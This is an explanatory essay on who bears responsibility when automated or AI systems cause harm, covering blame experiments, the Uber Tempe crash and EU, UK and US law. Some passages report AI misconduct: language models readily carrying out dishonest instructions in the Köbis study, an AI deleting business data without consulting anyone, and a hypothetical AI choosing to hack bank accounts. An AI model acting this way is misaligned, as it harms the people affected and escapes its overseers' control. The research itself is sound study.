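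Three parties with two choices each have only eight possible combinations, so an agency can check its rules by hand. With 40 parties there are about a trillion. Jiang and Naumov prove that no shortcut is likely to work for every set of rules. In complexity theory terms, checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete and checking for a gap is Π₃-complete, which roughly means that the second check involves an extra layer of "for every" and "there is". But checking that a mechanism has neither problem is only Π₂-complete, so it is easier in this sense than checking for a gap alone.

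### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and prove that, under certain assumptions, no acceptable way of dividing responsibility exists. They require four things of any division:

- Only parties who helped to cause the outcome receive a share.
- Nobody's share is larger than their ability to foresee the outcome, measured as a probability.
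- At least one party has a share that is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

The theorem concerns a loop in which people and AI agents respond to one another. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each agent an autonomy score from 0 to 1. They get it by multiplying how far the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The lowest score among the AI agents in the loop is Λ (lambda). They show that some outcomes depend only on the loop's members, and that none of the *n* members can foresee these with a probability above 1 − Λ. Together the members can therefore bear at most:

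*n* × (1 − Λ)

The members' maximum shares of responsibility add up to less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the limit the authors call the accountability horizon. For a loop of three, this limit is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3, which makes 0.9 in total, so a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More audits or a new oversight board would not help unless they also reduced the agents' autonomy.

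The theorem depends on a feedback loop as much as on the machine's autonomy. The benefits decision above runs in one direction, from score to caseworker to supervisor, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It might apply if an AI agent drafted a refusal, read the caseworker's objections, looked for new evidence and revised the draft. The proof also assumes that an agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would want and what it chooses independently, that the back-and-forth settles into one stable result, and that people can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they can influence it.

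Nobody has shown that a real public agency is beyond the horizon. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this confirms only that the model is consistent. In their worked examples, a hospital system has a Λ of 0.175, far below the limit for its loop of three. A group of trading agents comes close, at 0.621. They chose these figures for illustration, and it would be difficult to measure how independent a real agent's beliefs are.

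A more basic problem is that the requirements can conflict even without AI. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could foresee only a one-in-six chance of death, so the requirements limit his share of responsibility to one-sixth. Nobody else caused the death, so the other five-sixths would belong to no one. But almost everyone would hold him fully responsible because he knowingly took the risk. We can say the same of an agency that knowingly lets an unpredictable system decide who gets benefits.

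Kiener rejects the requirement that shares of responsibility add up to 1. If several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, there is no fixed total to reach and the contradiction disappears. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to groups, and note that courts already do something similar when they hold several defendants liable together for one indivisible harm. Their theorem is therefore good evidence against dividing responsibility into individual shares limited by foresight, but not evidence that responsibility disappears.

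An organisation beyond the horizon has to reduce the agents' autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or hold someone responsible for more than that person could foresee. A public body could openly choose the last option by having a senior official sign an agreement in advance to answer for whatever the system does. The official would have a strong reason to ask how the system fails before signing, and to refuse if nobody could tell her.

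## Whom do people blame, and do reviewers still feel responsible?

An official who agrees to answer for an automated system risks being blamed for failures she could do little to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over a system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", a phrase of Elish's that John Naughton quotes in his Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*. Naughton's examples are the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane that crashed, and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

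### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Federal investigators at the NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

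| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | It reclassified her as an unknown object that was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | It reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
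| 1.2 | It saw a bicycle directly in its path, too late to steer around it, and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the wheel |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as stationary, or as traffic in the next lane, and didn't detect that she was crossing in front of the car.

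Uber deliberately added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when it began. When the pause ended, the software could no longer avoid a collision. It was designed to slow the car only gently in that situation, even though harder braking might have reduced the impact.

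According to her phone records, Vasquez was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera in the car showed her looking down until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the collision, and gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause.

The investigators also criticised Uber. The company had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It could check the videos of its operators but rarely did, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety. The investigators called prolonged distraction a typical effect of working with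 automation and said Uber had done too little about that risk.

A year after the crash, Meyer (2019) reported that an Arizona prosecutor had cleared Uber of criminal liability. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

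Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have braked. But Uber had much more control over how likely operators were to get distracted and what would happen when they did. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and lost permission to test in Arizona, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

### When a driver and a car both make mistakes

Edmond Awad and colleagues used hypothetical crashes to test whether people generally blame machines less than humans. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an early version of a paper they published in 2020, they described cars in which a person and a machine shared control. Sometimes the person drove and the machine could step in, and sometimes the machine drove and the person could step in. They also included cars with only one driver, and cars with two human drivers or two machine drivers.

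In some of the stories, the main driver made a mistake that killed a pedestrian, and the second driver failed to prevent it. Participants consistently blamed the machine less when one driver was a person and the other a machine, but blamed the two about equally when both were people or both were machines. The gap therefore seems to depend on whether a driver was a person or a machine, not on who was driving and who was supervising. The Tempe crash closely resembles these stories.

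However, Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite two studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers. Their own experiments suggest that such results vary partly because people look for whoever chose the harmful act.

About 160 people each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. They rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately, each from 0 to 100.

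| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Once the AI had chosen the method, it made hardly any difference whether it had also chosen the goal. But when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the person and the AI, participants saw the person as more of a cause than they had seen the AI in the same role. When the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as an important cause too. This made them see the user as less of a cause, but it did not reduce how much of a cause they considered the AI.

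A caseworker who must approve every refusal formally makes the decision. People may therefore judge her like the user in the first version, even if in practice she accepts nearly everything the software recommends.

### Sharing a mistake with an AI colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants were told about a two-member team that processed bank loans, in which a human employee worked with either an AI system or another person. They then learned that an audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but were not told which member had caused it. They divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the human employee bore all of it.

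In the first experiment, people imagined themselves as the employee. They gave themselves 48 points when their partner was an AI system and 41 when it was a colleague. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points across the four experiments and appeared for both falsified financial information and a simple filing error.

People still went easier on themselves than on others. In the last experiment, participants gave themselves 56 points when they imagined working with an AI system, but gave 64 to an employee called Jo in the same position. Replacing a human partner with an AI one raised participants' own score by 10 points and Jo's by 9.

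The researchers think people assign less responsibility to an AI system because they see it as less free to choose. In the experiment that tested this, beliefs about autonomy accounted statistically for about 5 of the 12 points of difference. Whether people thought the AI had a mind did not explain the effect. The researchers measured beliefs about autonomy but didn't manipulate them, so they can't be sure that these beliefs caused the difference, but Carro and Lagnado's results suggest the same explanation.

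All four experiments used imaginary loan decisions, and none was preregistered, meaning the researchers did not publish their analysis plan beforehand. The scale also let participants assign responsibility only within the team. They could not, for example, have held a bank manager responsible for buying a bad model and giving staff no time to check it.

### Do reviewers feel responsible?

A reviewer who is blamed for an error may not feel responsible for it, and one who doesn't feel responsible has less reason to look carefully. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. The drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, ten times. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one. Depending on the group, an AI system either left all six available or blocked those it classified as unsafe,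 leaving four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash so that all participants would experience a failure.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than the other groups, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The group with one action also felt they knew less and had less influence on the crash, but they didn't hold the developer more responsible than the other groups did.

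The same group made the most accurate decisions, because the system offered them only the right action in the earlier rounds. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

An agency could make its reviewers feel responsible for a decision the software had really made by adding a second option that was obviously useless. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. They also ask whether the law should require a human overseer when a system works best without giving that person a real choice.

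These results can be reconciled with the loan experiments, in which working with an AI system made people accept more responsibility, if people feel responsible for what they think they could have prevented. An employee with an AI partner thinks she had more freedom to act than the AI did, while a drone operator with only one button knows she had almost no freedom.

Delegating a task can also make it easier to do wrong. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks that rewarded cheating. According to their preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, people asked for more cheating when they did not have to spell it out, for example when they could set a general goal or train the machine on examples. This happened whether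 or not they could choose whether to delegate.

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) explain that a vague instruction gives people an excuse, because someone who tells a machine to maximise profit has not told it to lie.

Köbis and colleagues also compared human agents with large language models that took instructions in ordinary language. People did not always request more cheating from the models than from the human agents, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently.

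These participants stood to gain money themselves, so the results don't show how public officials would act. But a manager who told benefits software to cut spending by a tenth could similarly avoid asking anyone to refuse valid claims. A human clerk might object to such an order or leak it to a newspaper, and using software would remove that check on the manager.

### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

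In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes one case, in which a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied what jurors heard about AI.

| What jurors heard | Jurors who sided with the patient |
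|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleeding too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as almost perfect, so learning its error rate makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it.

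Some of the extra blame is reasonable, because if the AI found the bleeding, jurors know that it was detectable and that the radiologist ignored a warning. A doctor who ignored a colleague's correct warning might deserve more blame too. None of the five versions included a human colleague, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra blame is specific to AI.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports a follow-up experiment with 282 people acting as jurors. The AI always flagged the scan correctly, and the radiologist always missed the bleeding. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (75 per cent) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (53 per cent) did.

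The experiment doesn't show whether jurors gave the radiologist credit for reading the scan twice or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. Either way, the arrangement that is safer in court also provides the independent human judgement needed to pool human and machine diagnoses.

### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

The radiologist was the only defendant in those cases, but in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Each juror considered two of four invented cases, which included a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted business data.

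Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the researchers' checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror gave it 65 per cent of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault in law, and asked them to divide the fault again. In the manuscript case, three jurors who had given identical first answers dealt with the AI's 15 per cent very differently.

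| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's share to the company. Juror B increased everyone's share in proportion. Juror C reduced the company's share and increased the victim's by 15 points. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced the damages by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $90,000 under Juror A's answer and $75,000 under Juror C's.

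Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent), some of its share went to the victim or the user. That count includes jurors like B, and any other case in which the company didn't take on the AI's whole share. When the researchers counted only answers in which the victim or user received more than a proportional increase, the figure fell to 26 of 95 (27 per cent).

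The lower figure is the better evidence that jurors shifted blame towards victims and users. Even that figure may be somewhat too high, because some jurors may just have had second thoughts, and no group answered twice with the AI still on the list to check for this.

### Why the experiments disagree

Several of these differences come from whom the researchers allowed people to blame. The loan experiments let people assign responsibility only to the human and the AI, so any responsibility they took from the AI had to go to the human. Carro and Lagnado used a separate scale for each party, so people could blame both heavily. Nguyen and colleagues removed the AI partway through. In Tempe, the decision to clear Uber similarly removed the company from the criminal case, although investigators had found serious faults in how it ran its tests.

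Whether the AI acts on its own or only gives advice also matters. The car in Awad's stories and the software that hacked bank accounts both acted on their own, while a risk score is only advice. Leib and colleagues used real money to test how people treat someone who follows advice. Some participants could keep £4, or keep £2.40 and send £1.60 to a climate charity. Before choosing, some read advice from a person or from the AI model GPT-4. Another 633 people could then spend up to 20 points of their own money to punish these participants.

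Participants spent an average of 5.4 points to punish someone who had kept everything after receiving no advice. They spent less, 4.3 points, if the person had followed advice to be selfish, and more, 6.1 points, if the person had ignored advice to share. They punished people equally whether the advice came from an AI or a human. But they considered selfish people more responsible after following an AI's advice than a human's, so what people say about responsibility may not predict whom they will punish.

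### The cost of disagreeing with the machine

In that experiment, following bad advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring good advice increased it by about an eighth. Radiologists are in a similar position. Grayson Baird, a researcher on the follow-up experiment, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that if a doctor disagrees with the AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you". He expects radiologists to protect themselves by accepting the AI's warnings, which would mean more scans, costs and anxiety for patients with nothing wrong.

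A simple calculation shows how unequal penalties can affect a reviewer's decisions. Let *q* be the chance, in her view, that the machine is wrong. Let *a* be the penalty she expects for a wrong override, and *b* the penalty for wrongly agreeing. Overriding is safer for her only if (1 − *q*)*a* is less than *qb*, which means:

*q* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

If a caseworker faces the same penalty for wrongly overriding the machine as for wrongly agreeing with it, she should override whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. But if her agency disciplines 75 of every 100 caseworkers who override wrongly and only 50 of every 100 who agree wrongly, she should override only when she is more than 60 per cent sure the machine is wrong. If she is 55 per cent sure, she protects herself by approving a decision she thinks is probably wrong.

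Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to go against an algorithm they agree with. A caseworker who expects newspapers to blame her for any child's death may investigate a family even when the score is low and she agrees with it. In Albright's research, by contrast, a lenient recommendation gave bail judges some protection from blame.

An agency can make the penalties more equal by examining wrong agreements as strictly as wrong overrides. This takes deliberate effort, because an override stands out in the file, while a wrong agreement looks like any other agreement. The agency could also record what evidence the reviewer had and how long she spent on the case. After a mistake, an investigator could use these records to judge whether she had a real chance to prevent it.

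## Whom does the law hold answerable?

To hold someone liable, a court has to find that they broke a legal duty, whereas mock jurors can blame anyone they like. Legal duties vary by country and by kind of harm. A patient injured by faulty software may have a strong claim, while a borrower wrongly turned down by similar software may have almost none.

### Human rights law

Human rights law holds the state answerable first. A government must not violate people's rights and must take reasonable steps to stop others from doing so. It must also give anyone with an arguable complaint a way to seek a remedy. These duties cover a benefits agency's software as much as its staff.

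Companies have a looser responsibility, which isn't binding under international law. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, endorsed by the Human Rights Council in 2011, expect them to look for ways their work might harm people's rights, prevent that harm and help repair any that occurs. A woman refused a loan by a private lender can't take the lender to the European Court of Human Rights. She can only complain there that her state failed to protect her, usually after losing in the national courts.

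In human rights law, a remedy also involves more than fixing the program, which is what people tend to mean by it in most discussions of algorithms. The state must stop the violation from happening again, repair the harm to the people affected and hold those responsible to account. Australia cancelled the Robodebt debts and repaid the money, but it did much less to hold officials to account.

These duties should arguably apply to a system's whole life, from the first idea to daily use. An agency can't check whether a tool discriminates if the developer never built in a way to record its results. So the developer should assess the risks to people's rights during design, and the deployer should do so again before and during use. A developer who sells the system should also tell the buyer what it is for, what data it needs and how accurate it is.

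This makes it easier to divide responsibility. Suppose a company builds a child-protection score from one city's records and warns buyers not to use it elsewhere without testing. If a rural county ignores the warning, the county is responsible for the resulting mistakes. If the company knew the score was unreliable for small families and did not disclose this, the company is responsible even if the county followed every instruction. Many real cases will be less clear, because the company's warning may be hard to find and the county may have only partly tested the score.

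Human rights law also offers an answer to Matthias, who worried about machines that nobody can predict. An organisation that chooses to use a system knowing it can't predict the effects may bear more responsibility for that reason, and it must limit what the system can do to people. Human rights law mostly lacks a quick way to make a company pay, so that depends on national law or, in Europe, on EU law.

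### Article 22, clause by clause

The most important European rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Its four paragraphs work like this:

1. People have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has legal effects. Refusing a loan or a job usually counts as similarly significant, but choosing which advertisement someone sees usually doesn't.
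2. There are three exceptions. A controller may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents.
3. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.
4. Even under an exception, the decision may not use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Safeguards must be in place as well.

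The first paragraph is worded as a "right", but the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't object.

Most of the difficulty with Article 22 comes from the word "solely". If an employee really considers the case and could change the result, the article doesn't apply, however heavily the employee relies on the software. European regulators have long said that a token reviewer doesn't count. But an outsider can't easily tell a token reviewer from a real one, so a company can avoid the article's safeguards by having someone approve the software's decisions without considering them. Earlier experiments found that even a conscientious reviewer may not improve the decisions.

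### When is a score a decision?

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled out one way of avoiding Article 22. A bank in Germany had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

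The court disagreed, ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give someone a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, applicants would lose their protection, because the lender would have to explain a score it didn't understand and the agency that calculated it wouldn't have to explain anything.

The ruling doesn't set a threshold for "strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. Judges in Virginia often ignored the risk score, so it would be hard to call the score the real decision there. Organisations could measure how often their staff override scores. A lender whose staff override two low scores in every thousand would struggle to show that they, and not the agency, decide.

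A second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, concerned what a refused customer is entitled to know. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check suggested that the customer could not afford it. The GDPR gives people in that position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the company that ran the check had to explain, in a form the customer could understand, which personal data it used and how.

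One acceptable way to explain a decision would be to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, but handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. For example, an agency might say that an applicant would have passed with another €200 a month in income, or without a missed payment from 2021. If the missed payment was somebody else's, the applicant would then know what to dispute. This kind of explanation is less useful against an unfair rule, because someone can learn that moving to another postcode would have helped without learning whether postcodes ought to matter.

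The court also limited companies' use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information from customers. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. European law therefore partly answers PoKempner's complaint that firms are reluctant to expose their methods, at least for people willing to go to court.

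### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions under the GDPR. Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and passenger ratings. As Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company temporarily suspended drivers whom its systems flagged for suspected fraud, such as making detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete.

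France's data protection regulator, CNIL, took part in the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found no human involvement in these suspensions, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. The effect was significant enough for Article 22 because a driver with a blocked account could not earn money through Uber. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own that have major consequences" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

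The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. It went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has stopped the practices. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million for sending their data outside the EU.

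Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company says its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. If the records show that an employee reviewed each permanent deactivation, that part of the decision should be overturned. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

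That figure covers one year and leaves out the suspensions for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers lost income. But Uber has a point about how the authority arrived at the amount. The GDPR caps such fines at €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and Rijo reports that Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The cap was therefore about €1.78 billion, and the fine is a little under half of that. A firm with a hundredth of Uber's turnover would have faced a cap of €20 million for treating as many drivers the same way. Tying the cap to turnover makes sense if the aim is to deter large companies, which might treat a small fine as a cost of doing business.

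The drivers get none of this money. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them find out how the algorithms affected their work, is preparing a class action for compensation. The drivers first complained in 2020, so even a quick victory would come more than six years after some of them lost their income. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or reverse fines of this size on appeal.

### What the EU AI Act requires

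The GDPR protects people mainly when software decides alone. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers many systems that only advise. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, such as judging whether someone is creditworthy, sorting job applicants and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The Act divides the duties between the developer, which it calls the "provider", and the deployer.

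| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, give oversight to trained people with real authority, keep logs for at least six months, and tell people that the system helps decide about them | 2 December 2027 |
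| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Assess the effect on people's rights before first use, and notify the regulator | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain, on request, the system's part in a decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, on paper |

The first three duties were to take effect in August 2026. The EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union nine days before they were due. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the deadline is now 2 August 2028.

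One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, when the timeline was last updated. Without standards, a developer would have had to guess how much testing or record-keeping a regulator would accept. But the people these systems assess must wait another 16 months for the protection.

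The date for Article 86 is less certain than the table suggests. The amended Article 113, which sets the dates, postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 should apply to it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are among those postponed. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can demand an explanation before then. The argument seems plausible, and courts may have to settle it.

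Article 86 will fill a gap in the GDPR once it clearly applies. If a caseworker follows a score after a real review, Article 22 does not cover the decision, but the applicant could still ask under Article 86 what part the score played. The deployer has to answer, even though the developer knows much more about the system. The deployer will therefore depend on the product's instructions, which may have been written for engineers.

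None of these articles entitles victims to compensation. Regulators will be able to fine a developer or deployer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching the duties in Articles 14 and 26, but, as with Uber, the money won't go to the people the system harmed.

### Who has to pay compensation?

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of the regulation. If several controllers are responsible for the harm, any one of them can be made to pay the victim in full and can then recover the others' shares. A controller avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. The victim has to prove the breach and the harm, and being upset in principle about an unlawful decision isn't enough.

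The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, settles an old argument over whether software is a product by treating it as one, including AI. A victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

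Victims also get help with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a judge can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the victim shows that this was likely. A similar rule could have helped subpostmasters challenge Horizon's accounts.

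But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A patient may have a claim against the developer if hospital software misses a brain bleed because of a defect. Someone wrongly refused a mortgage because of the same company's credit software has no claim under the directive, since the loss is purely financial. The directive doesn't cover discrimination by itself either.

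In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help with such claims. It would have left each country's negligence law in place but allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to presume that a company's fault had led to the system's harmful output. Governments could not agree on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. People who lose money or suffer discrimination must now rely on the GDPR and on national laws, which differ considerably across the EU's 27 members.

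Some opponents thought the AI Act and the revised product rules made the directive unnecessary. That is true for injuries, but most of the decisions in this dispute are about loans, benefits and jobs, where the harm is lost money or opportunities.

### Britain relaxes the rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. A stricter rule remains for sensitive data such as health records.

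The new rule allows automated decisions under some conditions, whereas the old one forbade them with some exceptions. A British company could therefore automate a suspension that its Dutch competitor could not. The change might be harmless if the safeguards work, but they all help people only after the decision, so an Uber driver whose account closes on Friday night still loses the weekend's income.

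The new law also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so at least an employee who only presses "confirm" does not count. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, wants this to be clearer. According to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee believes the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" is not sufficient.

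The Joint Committee on Human Rights' main complaint in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is that British law applies mostly once somebody uses a system. The committee also argues that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who are often weaker and less able to find the problem. Nissenbaum made much the same complaint about software companies in 1996. Karen Yeung, whose work for the Council of Europe stressed duties that apply before harm occurs, advised the committee.

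The committee proposes a law covering the whole supply chain, enforced by a regulator. Developers and deployers would have to take steps to prevent harm according to their role and the size of the risk. The riskiest systems would need approval before use. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but no such bill had appeared by the time the committee reported in September 2026, as Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

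The committee is right that responsibility should go to whoever can best prevent the harm, but that isn't always the developer. A local authority that chooses a harsh threshold, or gives caseworkers two minutes per file, has more control over those decisions than any vendor. A deployer can also be as powerful as the developer. The Home Office, for example, can test age-estimation software itself and refuse to buy it. A law that shifted all liability to developers would give such deployers less reason to be careful.

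### Three North American answers

A 2026 Colorado law, which replaced a broader 2024 act, divides fault between developer and deployer when an automated system leads to unlawful discrimination. This division suits cases like the cost-based hospital program, where the manufacturer chose what it would predict and the hospital decided to select patients automatically.

Dividing fault can leave the victim without full compensation. Suppose a court finds that a tenant lost $10,000, and that the developer was 70 per cent at fault and the landlord 30 per cent. Colorado courts usually make each defendant pay only its own share, so if the developer has gone bankrupt, the tenant gets $3,000. Under the GDPR's rule, the landlord could have to pay the whole $10,000 and then try to recover $7,000 from the developer. That is harder on the landlord but fairer to the tenant, who chose neither the software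 nor its developer.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a challenge to the use of COMPAS scores in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge who sent him to prison mentioned his high scores. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores properly because the company behind COMPAS kept its weights secret. He also objected that the tool compared him with a group instead of judging him individually, and that it took his sex into account.

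The court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the facts that went into the score and dispute the result, and because the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. In future, judges could consider a COMPAS score but not let it determine whether someone went to prison. They also had to receive written warnings, including that the weights were secret, that nobody had yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

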